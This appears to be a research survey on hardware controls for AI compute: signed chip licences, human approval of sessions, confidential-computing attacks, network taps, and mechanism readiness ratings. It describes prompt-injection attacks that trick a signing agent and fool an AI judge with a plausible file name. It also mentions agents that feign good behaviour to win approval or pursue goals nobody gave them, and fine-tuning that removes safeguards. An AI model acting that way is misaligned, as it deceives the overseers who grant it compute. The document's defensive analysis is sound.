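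Buterin describes a scheme in which each industrial AI chip would have a trusted component that lets it keep running only if it receives signatures every week from three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. Consumer hardware would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the rule to it.

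The same signatures would work on every chip, so the bodies could not stop one company's chips while leaving another's running. Buterin regards this as a safeguard against exemptions for armed forces. The bodies would also not be approving any particular owner, server or session, so a stolen chip that received the week's signatures would run like any other. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, because a computation that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

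*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead proposes licences specific to each chip. Petrie again suggests requiring signatures from several independent parties, so that stealing one party's key is not enough. Different batches of chips could also use different keys to limit the damage from a theft. The paper does not specify who the parties would be, but mentions domestic regulators and countries that have signed an international agreement.

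An institution can sign each week without a person making a new decision, because its staff could set a computer to sign every Monday. If a person is to decide each time, the institution's own procedures have to require it.

A rule that requires every signature fails whenever any signer is missing. If each of three bodies is independently unavailable 5% of the time, all three are available 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7%, of the time. Approval then fails about 14.3% of the time, or more than seven weeks a year if signatures are required weekly. The table applies the same assumption to other rules.

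| Signatures required | Chance that approval fails | Signers an attacker must control to approve unauthorised work | Signers needed to block approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 9.8% | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 3 | 3 |

A three-of-five rule is far more reliable than a three-of-three rule. An attacker still has to control three signers, but can choose them from five. However, Buterin wants a way to pause AI, and a unanimous rule suits that purpose because any one body can stop the chips. Under a three-of-five rule, two bodies that saw an emergency could not impose a pause on the other three.

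Real signers are not fully independent, since one network failure could cut off several at once. If all three were always unavailable at the same times, the three-of-three and two-of-three rules would both fail 5% of the time. Overlapping failures therefore make the three-of-three rule more reliable than the table suggests and the two-of-three rule less reliable. If the bodies have several days to sign, an hour's outage does no harm, and the relevant figure is the chance that one of them misses the whole period.

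### How often a person would have to approve

A person could approve each licence period, each session or each request. More frequent approval can stop more kinds of misuse, but it makes an automatic service wait for people more often.

| Approval for each | What it can stop | What it leaves open | Effect on restarts and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence period, such as a week | Continued use by an owner who has lost permission | Any job during the period | None while the chips still have valid licences |
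| Session | A job that someone starts with a stolen password, or that an AI system starts by itself | Misuse after the session starts | Every restart and every added server waits for a person, unless one approval covers several |
| Request | One harmful request, if the approver recognises it | Requests that the approver misjudges | The service can run only as fast as people can approve |

In Petrie's designs, a chip loses its allowance when it loses power, so a restart after a power cut could need a new signature even if approval is normally weekly.

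Suppose a service has 200 servers, each of which restarts once every 20 days on average. If every session needed approval, people would have to approve about ten restarts a day. The service would lose very little capacity if somebody responded within five minutes each time. But suppose the service also adds 40 servers every morning as customers start work. One person who took a minute over each approval would need 40 minutes to start them all, and three hours and 20 minutes to restart the whole service after a power cut. Yin and Wang showed that a protected GPU can load a large model in seconds, so human approval could easily become the slowest part of starting a server.

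One approval could cover all 40 servers, which would remove most of the delay, but an attacker who deceived the approver once would then get 40 servers instead of one.

Having a person approve every request is practical only for rare operations. If a service received ten requests a second and a person needed five seconds to consider each, it would need 50 people working at all times. Sambrook and Sovio rule out such frequent signing even for their mostly automatic system, because one of its checks uses an AI model that handles fewer than one request per second. They intend the system for infrequent, valuable operations such as certifying a document.

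Thiergart and colleagues make a similar choice for AI research. Outside the Weight Enclaves, AI models may write and run experiments in confined environments without full human review of the code. A company that automates its research would otherwise have to wait for a reviewer before each experiment.

Longer periods leave time for more people to take part. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people an AI agent affects should decide at regular intervals whether it may continue. Supporters and objectors each contribute from a budget of a special governance currency. The system measures each side's strength by adding the square roots of its contributions and squaring the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each therefore count as (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)², or 100, while one objector who gives 36 counts as 36. The supporters win despite spending only 20 units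 in total, because there are more of them.

If support exceeds opposition by a large enough margin, the agent receives a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. Starting an agent requires a margin at least as large as continuing one. The proposal is a mathematical model that assumes some other system can confirm that each participant is a distinct human.

### Misuse of an open signing session

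People have long used hardware keystores, such as hardware security modules, to sign software and documents. Sambrook and Sovio studied what changes when an AI agent makes the requests. Once a signing session is open, the keystore signs whatever the agent sends. It cannot distinguish a request the operator wants from one prompted by an instruction an attacker has placed in an email the agent reads. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of the wrong person.

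Sambrook and Sovio added further checks around the keystore. The system registers each agent and opens a short session, which in the tests lasted five minutes and allowed at most 15 signatures. It restricts the agent to a list of permitted tools. If the operator already knows which document needs a signature, the system records its hash before the agent reads anything from outside, and later refuses to sign a document with a different hash. A second AI model then judges whether each request fits the operator's original instructions. If there is no recorded hash, the system asks a person.

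They tested three AI models on a set of published attacks, adapted to signing tasks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attacker's aim | Trials | Without the added checks | With all the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent sign a different document | 72 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Make the agent sign another document before its main task | 36 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Steal the private key | 36 | 22.2% (key in an ordinary file) | 0% |

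In the first two rows, the keystore was already in use before the researchers added the other checks, and the attacks still succeeded in 18 of 108 trials. In the last row, moving the key into a keystore stopped the attack because the agent no longer had a file to read. The keystore therefore prevented theft of the key but not its misuse. The researchers ran these attacks against software that imitates a keystore. They also ran the system successfully with a physical security chip but did not repeat the attacks on it.

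The hash check gives a firm guarantee only when the operator knows the document in advance. An instruction such as "sign whatever needs signing in my inbox" doesn't specify a document to check against. In tests with instructions like this, attackers who tampered with a tool's description succeeded in 87% of trials against one model and in every trial against another. Requiring a person's approval reduced both figures to zero, but no person took part in the tests, and the system treated the lack of an answer as a refusal. In a separate test with harmless tasks, the software approved requests automatically. These experiments show that the system asked for approval when it should have, but not how often a real approver would have made the right decision.

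The AI judge blocked all 60 of the attacker's attempts to replace "contract.txt" with "appendix_b.txt", but none of the 60 attempts to replace it with the more believable "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". It was given details such as the file's name and size, but not its contents. A person given only those details might do no better.

Approval to start an inference session has the same weakness on a larger scale, because the server may then process thousands of requests that the approver never sees.

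### Habit, coercion and deception

People who receive many approval requests may begin to accept them without reading them. Sambrook and Sovio cite earlier research that treats this approval fatigue as a vulnerability, since an attacker can trigger many requests and hide a harmful one among them. They mainly respond by reducing the number of requests. An operator who records the right hash in advance doesn't need to approve anything later, so people review only the cases that fixed rules can't settle. The AI judge can also reject crude attacks before they reach a person, but an attacker who picks a plausible file name gets past it. Sambrook and Sovio plan to limit requests per session, which their prototype does not yet do.

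Asking for approval only once creates a different problem. Sambrook and Sovio describe a flaw, found in a commercial programming tool in 2025, that let an attacker change a configuration file after the user had approved it. The tool identified the file by name, so the approval still applied after the change, even though the file now contained a command the user had never seen.

Coercion is harder to detect, because a signature made under threat is as valid as any other. Requiring a second approver means an attacker has to threaten two people, and if approvers rotate, the attacker also has to find out who is on duty. Thiergart and colleagues also propose monitoring staff in the most sensitive jobs and suspending a person's access when warning signs appear. These measures help protect a company against criminals and foreign agents, but its own government might be able to order every approver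 to sign. Buterin's proposal to require approval from three international bodies partly addresses this, because a single government would find it harder to compel all three.

An attacker can also deceive an approver who is acting freely, and the attacker may be the AI system that needs the approval. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem for their proposal. The participants judge an agent partly by its past behaviour, so an agent could behave well for several periods to win support it would not otherwise deserve.

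Their design limits what such an agent could gain. The agent has no governance currency of its own and can't contribute to either side. Outside safety evaluations would also cap the computing budget, and participants can't raise the cap, so even a completely deceived group could not release more than that amount. Chandra and colleagues consider this kind of vote inappropriate for agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, and exclude them.

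## Attacks on the hardware, and checks that do not rely on it

Key release, chip licences and hardware-enforced approval all rely on the assumption that a chip keeps its secrets and runs the firmware it reports. Since September 2025, academic researchers have repeatedly broken that assumption on the Intel and AMD server processors that confidential computing for AI depends on. Some of the attacks require opening the server, while others need only control of its software. Intel and AMD do not claim that their products stop most physical attacks. AMD has released or scheduled fixes for several of the software attacks.

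### Physical attacks on protected memory

A TEE encrypts the data it keeps in the server's memory modules, which sit outside the processor. This encryption is supposed to protect the data even if someone opens the server and places an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a module to watch or disturb the traffic between them.

Server TEEs encrypt memory less strictly than Intel's earlier version for personal computers did. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that relaxing the encryption let the protected area grow from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The same data at the same memory address now always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The processor also can't detect whether the encrypted data it reads is an old copy.

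Researchers published four interposer attacks on these TEEs within a year. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, developed with the University of Birmingham. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap soon afterwards (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). Both attacks worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap researchers then extended their method to DDR5, the type in current servers, and called the result TEE.fail. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a cheaper device that also works on DDR5.

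| Attack | Protection it broke | Access and equipment | Result | Response and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Limited access to the motherboard and a device costing under €50 | Access to protected data | Intel and AMD planned advisories; the researchers see no easy fix |
| WireTap, October 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Physical access and about $1,000 of equipment | Theft of an attestation key | Intel called it out of scope |
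| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access, control of the operating system and under $1,000 of equipment | Theft of an Intel attestation key, and of signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Both companies called it out of scope; no fix for existing chips |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit, control of the server's software and $159 of parts | On TDX, control of protected memory and forged attestation | The researchers warned both companies in advance; an optional Intel mode blocks part of the attack |

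People who sell or use TEEs have often dismissed physical attacks as laboratory work. Earlier research had put the cost of a setup for such an attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand equipment, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

DDRop is also harder to notice. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic, and had to slow the memory down to do it, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). DDRop runs at full speed and drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. A technician could install it in minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

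In *TEE.fail* (2025), a short security announcement, Intel maintained its earlier position that its products do not cover such attacks. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption on current processors through an update, so the chips already in data centres will stay vulnerable. Tom's Hardware reports in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that Intel plans to drop SGX in favour of TDX after a coming generation of server processors. However, TEE.fail and DDRop both worked against TDX.

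Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) argues that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to resist. The companies do state in their documents that they exclude physical attacks. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the firm that runs the building, and the exclusion means they still have to.

The interposers attack the server's main memory, not the GPU's. That doesn't show that the GPU is more secure, because outside researchers started studying NVIDIA's system late. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) set out to explain its inner workings as a foundation for later security research.

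### What an attacker can do with one stolen attestation key

All SGX and TDX attestation on an Intel server depends on one key, which Intel certifies. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign reports for software running unprotected on any computer. Those reports would have a valid signature, a fresh nonce and whatever measurements the verifier required.

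The researchers then defeated NVIDIA's attestation without breaking an NVIDIA chip. They already controlled the processor's half of the evidence, so they could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. A chat program for a language model then ran without any TEE while passing the checks for NVIDIA Confidential Computing. A key service that relied on those checks would have sent a model's decryption key to an unprotected machine. This attack is possible when a verifier does not confirm that the processor and the GPU are in the same server.

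One broken server therefore weakens every verifier that accepts any genuine Intel processor. Chuang and colleagues suggest two partial remedies, which several blockchain services are adopting. A verifier can require proof that the hardware is in a known cloud data centre, or it can accept only listed processors in places it considers physically secure. A key stolen from a processor that isn't on the list is then worthless. (Petrie's main design for security blocks avoids this particular problem, because the blocks contain no secret to steal.)

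With DDRop, De Meulemeester and colleagues forged an attestation without stealing a key. They started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one. The genuine Intel hardware then signed the false record. TDX's stronger optional mode stops an attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but it doesn't stop this forgery.

An attacker can also mislead a customer without breaking any chip. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of attested TLS, which combines attestation with the ordinary encryption of web connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert the connection, so that the customer checks a legitimate server but encrypts data for a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence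 to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, among other systems. An IETF working group is adding mathematical checks of the protocol to its standards process.

### Attacks through software alone

A cloud company controls both the hypervisor (the software that runs a server's virtual machines) and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server). AMD calls interposer attacks out of scope, but it can't do the same for attacks through the hypervisor or BIOS, because it designed SEV-SNP on the assumption that both may be hostile.

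Some of these attacks use traces that a running program leaves, such as the time an operation takes or data left in the processor's cache (a small, fast memory). In November 2026 a team from ETH Zurich and Google published *SKYFALL*, which describes an attack that reads such traces on AMD processors. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team recovered a disk-encryption key from a protected virtual machine. They had altered the machine to pause while the key was exposed, though they say a known technique could make this unnecessary. The result matters for key release because a server that decrypts a model also has to handle the key inside its processor. AMD lists a fix dated August 2026 and planned to send the firmware to server makers in November.

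For other leaks, AMD leaves the defence to programmers. In *TDXRay* (2026), its response to a study of side effects on Intel TDX, AMD wrote that the research revealed no new vulnerability in AMD products. It recommended constant-time code, which takes the same time to run whatever the secret is. Such code helps against timing attacks, but Chuang and colleaguesTook signing keys from it in an AMD virtual machine by watching the machine's memory traffic.

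In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues used only software to interfere with a program running inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, not just read its data. According to idw's *StackWarp* (2026), the researchers advise operators to install AMD's updates and consider turning off hyperthreading, which runs two tasks on one processor core, for the most sensitive virtual machines.

A group at ETH Zurich found a flaw in how AMD's processors start. A small security processor inside the chip sets up the protection for virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. To do this, it sends instructions and data across the chip's internal wiring. But the BIOS and the hypervisor, which AMD tells customers not to trust, can change how that wiring routes messages. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that the security processor can therefore finish its work without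 detecting that its messages never arrived and the protection is not in place.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) used this weakness to read and change a victim's memory and to forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware dates the disclosure to April 2026 (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*), and AMD issued firmware patches. *Staleus* (2026) reached a similar result by giving the security processor and the main processor different versions of the same memory.

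Another attack, *Mior* (2026), followed in November. It needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. The team read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts, and in a separate test gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. The team tested only one AMD Zen 5 chip, but suspects that the two previous generations are also vulnerable. AMD lists a firmware fix from August and planned to give server makers the full update in December.

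The earlier patch for Fabricked did not prevent Mior because Mior is a separate flaw. More flaws may follow, because the routing settings cover dozens of components and nobody can test every combination. Researchers have not yet examined the internal wiring of Intel and Arm processors as closely.

Patches help because a verifier can refuse old firmware. AMD strengthened this check by making each attestation key depend on the firmware version, so that a chip running old firmware can't sign as an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret seed behind these keys from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Someone with a chip's seed could make it appear up to date whatever firmware it ran, and would still have the seed after a new patch. A cautious verifier might have to stop accepting that generation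 altogether.

### Compromised manufacture and vendor keys

De Meulemeester and colleagues note that someone could tamper with a server in transit by planting an interposer or swapping in a modified memory module. An inspector who knew what to look for could find an added circuit board, but a change inside the chip is much harder to find, and no update can repair it after delivery. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues that covers circuits from an outside design supplier that have a hidden function, minute alterations to the silicon, and the substitution of one chip for another inside the package. The survey found that no single test gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

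Stealing the manufacturer's own keys would do more damage than stealing any one chip's. A thief could use the key that certifies chips to create credentials for fake ones, or the key that signs firmware to produce malicious firmware that passes secure boot. The manufacturer's government might also demand access to the keys. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

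An intruder in the infrastructure may want to change a model's answers rather than steal its weights. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, which describes a demonstration with NVIDIA of how a compromise below the model could affect the model and its reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells protection for firmware and hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. NVIDIA's participation still makes the finding notable, because its own products are part of the infrastructure.

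### An owner with the hardware in hand

A remote intruder has to find a way into the server, avoid notice and work entirely through software, and a patch may end the intrusion. The server's owner already controls the BIOS, the hypervisor and the building, can refuse a patch, and can ruin several chips while learning to break one. Cankaya adds that a state could practise in secret on a copy of the whole system and then use only attacks that worked reliably.

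Which remedies are useful depends on who the attacker is. An AI developer that trusts a large cloud company's guards can reasonably require its key service to accept only processors in that company's data centres. That rule doesn't protect against the cloud company itself, or against a government that can order the company to open a server. Confidential computing is still useful against remote intruders, and against staff who can use the administration software but can't reach the machines.

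Manufacturers can make physical attacks harder. flexHEG and the SL5 draft would use enclosures or chips that erase their secrets when someone tampers with them. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection for the back of its reprogrammable chips into the silicon. The report does not cover AI accelerators. Even on an accelerator, this protection would not cover an interposer in the main memory, which sits outside the chip.

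Cankaya doubts that any seal or sensor will soon give full assurance against an adversary whose abilities are unknown, and therefore proposes to watch the hardware as well. Under the proposal, an agreement between rival states would need several kinds of observation:

- Guards or cameras would record who enters the data centre and which devices they touch.
- Sensors would watch for unusual radio signals or sounds, which could carry data out of the building. They would send the other side only an alarm.
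- Inspectors would examine seals, cables and monitoring equipment at random intervals. They would also check who had made each monitoring device.

Inspectors would not have to take chips apart, because each side would distrust any processor it had not made itself, even after an inspection. These measures suit the published attacks fairly well, since an interposer may leave no trace in software but somebody has to install it on the server in person.

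Observation deters only an owner who wants to avoid being caught. For this case, Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. A state that meant to break an agreement openly could send the inspectors home, but one that wanted to cheat and keep the agreement's benefits would have to avoid detection every time it cheated.

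### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

GPUs report how busy they are, their temperature and their power use. An auditor could compare these readings, called telemetry, with the work the operator has declared. But the software that collects them runs on the operator's machine, so the operator could falsify them. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes criminals who mined cryptocurrency on other people's servers and altered NVIDIA's monitoring software to conceal it. An operator could alter the software more easily than those criminals because it owns the server.

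Cankaya's alternative is to collect evidence outside the AI chips, on the cables that connect them. The system needs no new accelerators and could in principle use parts that are already on sale. It would work in five steps:

1. Network taps copy the data passing along the cables and compute a hash of it.
2. The auditor receives the signed hashes and nothing else. The operator keeps the original data, which includes customers' questions and the company's secrets.
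3. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the data behind them. Altered data would no longer match its hash.
4. The data goes into a secure computing environment with no outside connection. Computers there repeat the declared work, using the same model and inputs, and compare the results with the recorded traffic.
5. The environment releases only an answer in a form both sides have agreed, such as whether the job followed the rules.

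The hashes commit the operator to one account of what happened before it knows which parts the auditor will check. The taps can be simple, with no software to reprogram. Only repeating the work requires complicated computers, and each side can supply its own and compare the answers. If zero-knowledge proofs become practical, Cankaya would use them instead of repeating the work, because they show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

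Cankaya wants the records to identify every pass through a model, because totals, such as the share of computing spent on training, would reveal too little. The hardest violation to catch is an approved model doing forbidden work, such as helping a covert influence campaign, because the hardware, software and weights all match what was declared.

Checking a small sample of jobs can be enough to catch an operator who cheats often. If an auditor checks a share *p* of all jobs at random, and each check is conclusive, the chance of catching at least one of *n* unauthorised jobs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

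| Unauthorised jobs | Chance of detection when checking 0.1% | Chance of detection when checking 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 500 | 39% | 99.3% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

Repeating 1% of the work would probably miss a single forbidden job but catch a forbidden service that ran for weeks. This adds about 1% to the original computing, or 3% if three separate machines repeat the same work as a cross-check.

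### A gateway that neither side has to trust

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues worked out the tap in more detail, for a data centre with 100,000 or more accelerators. Their Secure Gateway Device sits between the data centre's internal network and the outside world. Every cable out of the building has to pass through one of these devices, and physical monitoring has to ensure that no other route exists.

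The gateway has to stop both sides from smuggling out information. An operator could hide the results of a secret job in ordinary traffic, for example in the exact timing of messages or in technical fields that normally hold arbitrary numbers, so the gateway evens out the timing and overwrites those fields with random values.

Anyone who chose the random values alone could hide messages in them. The operator and the auditor therefore each commit to a number, then reveal it, and the device combines the two. Neither can steer the result, because each has to commit before seeing the other's number.

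An auditor might try to extract trade secrets through the gateway. To prevent this, the line that carries hashes to the auditor passes through an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that sends a copy of the light to the operator. The operator can then confirm that the auditor receives correct hashes and nothing more. Both sides rely on the physics of the splitter, so they don't have to trust the same chip.

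### Costs and limits of the taps

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and its parts to be fairly cheap. For a complete system, Cankaya's working paper sets a target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months, whereas new chip features take years.

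The operator has to store the original data for as long as the agreement requires. When a chat service sends an answer one token at a time, each token comes with about 200 bytes of overhead. A service producing a million tokens a second would generate about 200 megabytes of overhead a second, or 17 terabytes a day, not counting customers' files and questions.

Repeating an AI computation exactly is also difficult, because the results can differ slightly from one run to the next. An operator could hide a message in differences that look random. Customers' questions could also carry hidden messages, because people can write anything in them and the gateway doesn't rewrite them.

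A mismatch can have an innocent cause. A cosmic ray might have flipped a bit, or the checking software might have misjudged an unusual case. The agreement would soon collapse if the auditor treated every fault as a violation, but the checks would deter nobody if operators could always blame a fault. Cankaya wants extensive testing beforehand to learn what normal errors look like, and an agreed series of steps that disclose progressively more until they establish whether the mismatch was accidental or deliberate.

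A secret job can still run behind the gateway, which is meant to stop the results from leaving unnoticed. This is easier for a training run, which produces an enormous file of weights, than for inference, where the useful output may be a page of text. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues plan further taps on the cables between accelerators, which would record more of the computation itself. Neither kind of tap covers a data centre that the operator has not declared.

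Taps and recomputation also detect unauthorised work only after it has run. They can support an agreement between parties who fear exposure, but they can't replace a mechanism that blocks unauthorised work before it runs on a model whose first misuse would be a disaster.

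## What attestation and approval cannot show

Even if manufacturers fixed every known flaw, so that no chip leaked a key or signed a false report, attestation would prove only which software each server in the scheme was running. That software could still behave badly, and a customer could still misuse it even if a person approved every session. Anyone with other hardware could ignore the scheme.

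### Known software can still behave badly

A measurement identifies a program and, if the loader also hashes the weights, a model. Somebody still has to test the model to learn whether it is safe. Secure hardware could attest that a particular test ran on particular weights, but not that the test covered the right problems. In the September 2026 survey, Ansari found that Amazon, OpenAI and Google all had tools for testing models and reporting the results, but none signed the reports. A developer could therefore leave out a bad result, or test a different model from the one it sells.

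Many models also write out their reasoning as they work. Anthropic lets customers read this text, while OpenAI shows only summaries. A monitor can search the written reasoning for signs of deception, but Ansari warns that it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Finding no signs of deception is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour.

Customers can also change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. This can remove the model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, cites an experiment that removed them from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. It took ten examples and cost less than $0.20. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, a verifier would detect it by checking their hash, but not by checking only the loader.

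### Misuse within an approved session

The server signs its report before users send their prompts. The approver also has to decide before then, so even one who never makes a mistake cannot see the prompts. A bank might use an approved model to write payment reminders, while a fraudster with an account at the same service uses it to write fake ones. The measurements are the same for both. Ansari therefore marks attestation as "not applicable" against dishonest users, whatever their resources.

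Tools widen this gap because they can run on a machine that the server's attestation report does not cover. With the services Ansari examined, a customer's software usually sends a list of available tools along with the prompt. The model's output calls one of them, and the customer's own computer often runs it. Anthropic and Google sign parts of the model's intermediate work, and the next request to Google's Gemini 3 Pro fails if a required signature is missing. The provider can use these signatures to confirm that nobody has altered the record, but outsiders cannot, and the signatures don't show that the action was harmless.

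A malicious instruction in a document or web page can redirect an agent during a session, or an agent might pursue a goal that nobody gave it. The attestation report would remain valid in both cases because the program has not changed.

A possible improvement is to issue a certificate with every answer, linking the answer to the prompt, the weights and the protected environment that produced it. Ansari rates this as needing research and development. The certificates would create a reliable record, but somebody would still have to read it to find misuse. Ansari compares monitoring individual prompts to surveillance of communications, and finds the law on it unsettled.

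Confidential computing sharpens the conflict between privacy and monitoring for abuse. Google keeps prompts and answers for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models, so that it can look for abuse. An operator whose service hid prompts from it could not do this. The service could instead run a filter inside the protected program. Attestation would show that the filter was running, but not how much misuse it caught.

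### Ansari's twenty hardware mechanisms

The April 2026 survey by Ansari puts attestation and licences alongside many other ways of controlling AI hardware. It uses four ratings, adapted from the nine technology readiness levels that engineers use to describe how mature an invention is:

- "Currently deployable" (levels 7–9) means that a working prototype or production system exists.
- "Near-term" (levels 4–6) means that the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
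- "Requires R&D" (levels 2–3) means that it is plausible but has no working prototype.
- "Speculative" (level 1) means that nobody has a clear way to build it.

| Function | Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable |
| Monitoring | Software that recognises AI training from a cluster's activity | Currently deployable with a cooperative operator; near-term against evasion |
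| Monitoring | Identity checks on customers who rent computing | Near-term |
| Monitoring | Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Monitoring | Counters on the chip that measure its calculations | Requires R&D |
| Monitoring | Chip location checks | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Monitoring | Chip registries and analysis of trade data | Near-term for registries; currently deployable for trade data |
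| Verification | TEE attestation of workloads | Requires R&D |
| Verification | Proof of how a developer trained a model | Requires R&D |
| Verification | Records from flexHEG devices | Requires R&D |
| Verification | Remote attestation with renewable licences | Near-term on commercial TEEs; requires R&D against states |
| Verification | Signatures from several parties before a training run | Speculative |
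| Verification | Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Enforcement | Cloud companies' power to refuse customers | Currently deployable |
| Enforcement | Limits on connections between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
| Enforcement | Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D |
| Enforcement | Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
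| Enforcement | Export controls | Currently deployable |
| Enforcement | Licences for large training runs | Currently deployable as reporting; requires R&D in hardware |
| Enforcement | Controls on chip factories and their equipment | Currently deployable for monitoring; near-term for full control of production |

Every version that Ansari rates as deployable works outside the chip, through company records, power meters, inspectors or trade law. Some of these versions are less reliable than the rating suggests. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. No published study measures how often power monitoring misclassifies other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

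Approval by several parties is the only mechanism rated solely "speculative". It has no prototype, and its designers haven't decided who would sign or what would happen if one party failed to respond. Ansari finds more generally that a treaty between rival states would depend most on the least mature mechanisms.

The April survey sorts adversaries into three tiers. Commercial firms mostly look for weaknesses in software, which signed firmware can address. Well-funded private groups can also attack individual chips with commercially available equipment. Nation states can take chips apart in specialist laboratories, but even they could not afford to do this to thousands of chips, so Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture a more serious threat. Against companies and private groups, the hardware only has to make cheating cost more than complying.

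### Ansari's twenty inference mechanisms

The September survey covers controls on how models are run, many of them in ordinary software. Its evidence comes from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI documentation as of 22 May 2026. Ansari calls the rating scale identical to April's, but the definitions differ. "Currently deployable" now means that a major provider uses the underlying technology in production, so a prototype is no longer enough. "Near-term" means roughly two to three years and "requires R&D" roughly five to ten.

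The last column below gives the rating against a deployer with a state's resources. A deployer is whoever runs the model for users.

| Function | Mechanism | Readiness | Against a state-level deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Counting tokens for each request | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
| Monitoring | Classifying work by which parts of a model it activates | Near-term | Inadequate |
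| Monitoring | Separate counts of cached text and hidden reasoning | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
| Monitoring | Recording which region served a request | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
| Monitoring | Account identity and request tracing | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
| Monitoring | Power and cost of each request | Speculative | Inadequate |
| Verification | TEE attestation of inference | Near-term | Partial |
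| Verification | Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Requires R&D | Inadequate |
| Verification | Hardware certificate for each answer | Requires R&D | Inadequate |
| Verification | Signed tool requests and agent records | Currently deployable | Partial |
| Verification | Reports of capability tests | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
| Verification | Logs of retrieved documents and citations | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
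| Verification | Access to the model's written reasoning | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
| Enforcement | Licensing and access control | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
| Enforcement | Output filters | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
| Enforcement | Limits on where inference runs | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
| Enforcement | Rate limits | Currently deployable | Partial |
| Enforcement | Rules on what agents may do | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
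| Enforcement | Permission and isolation for tools | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
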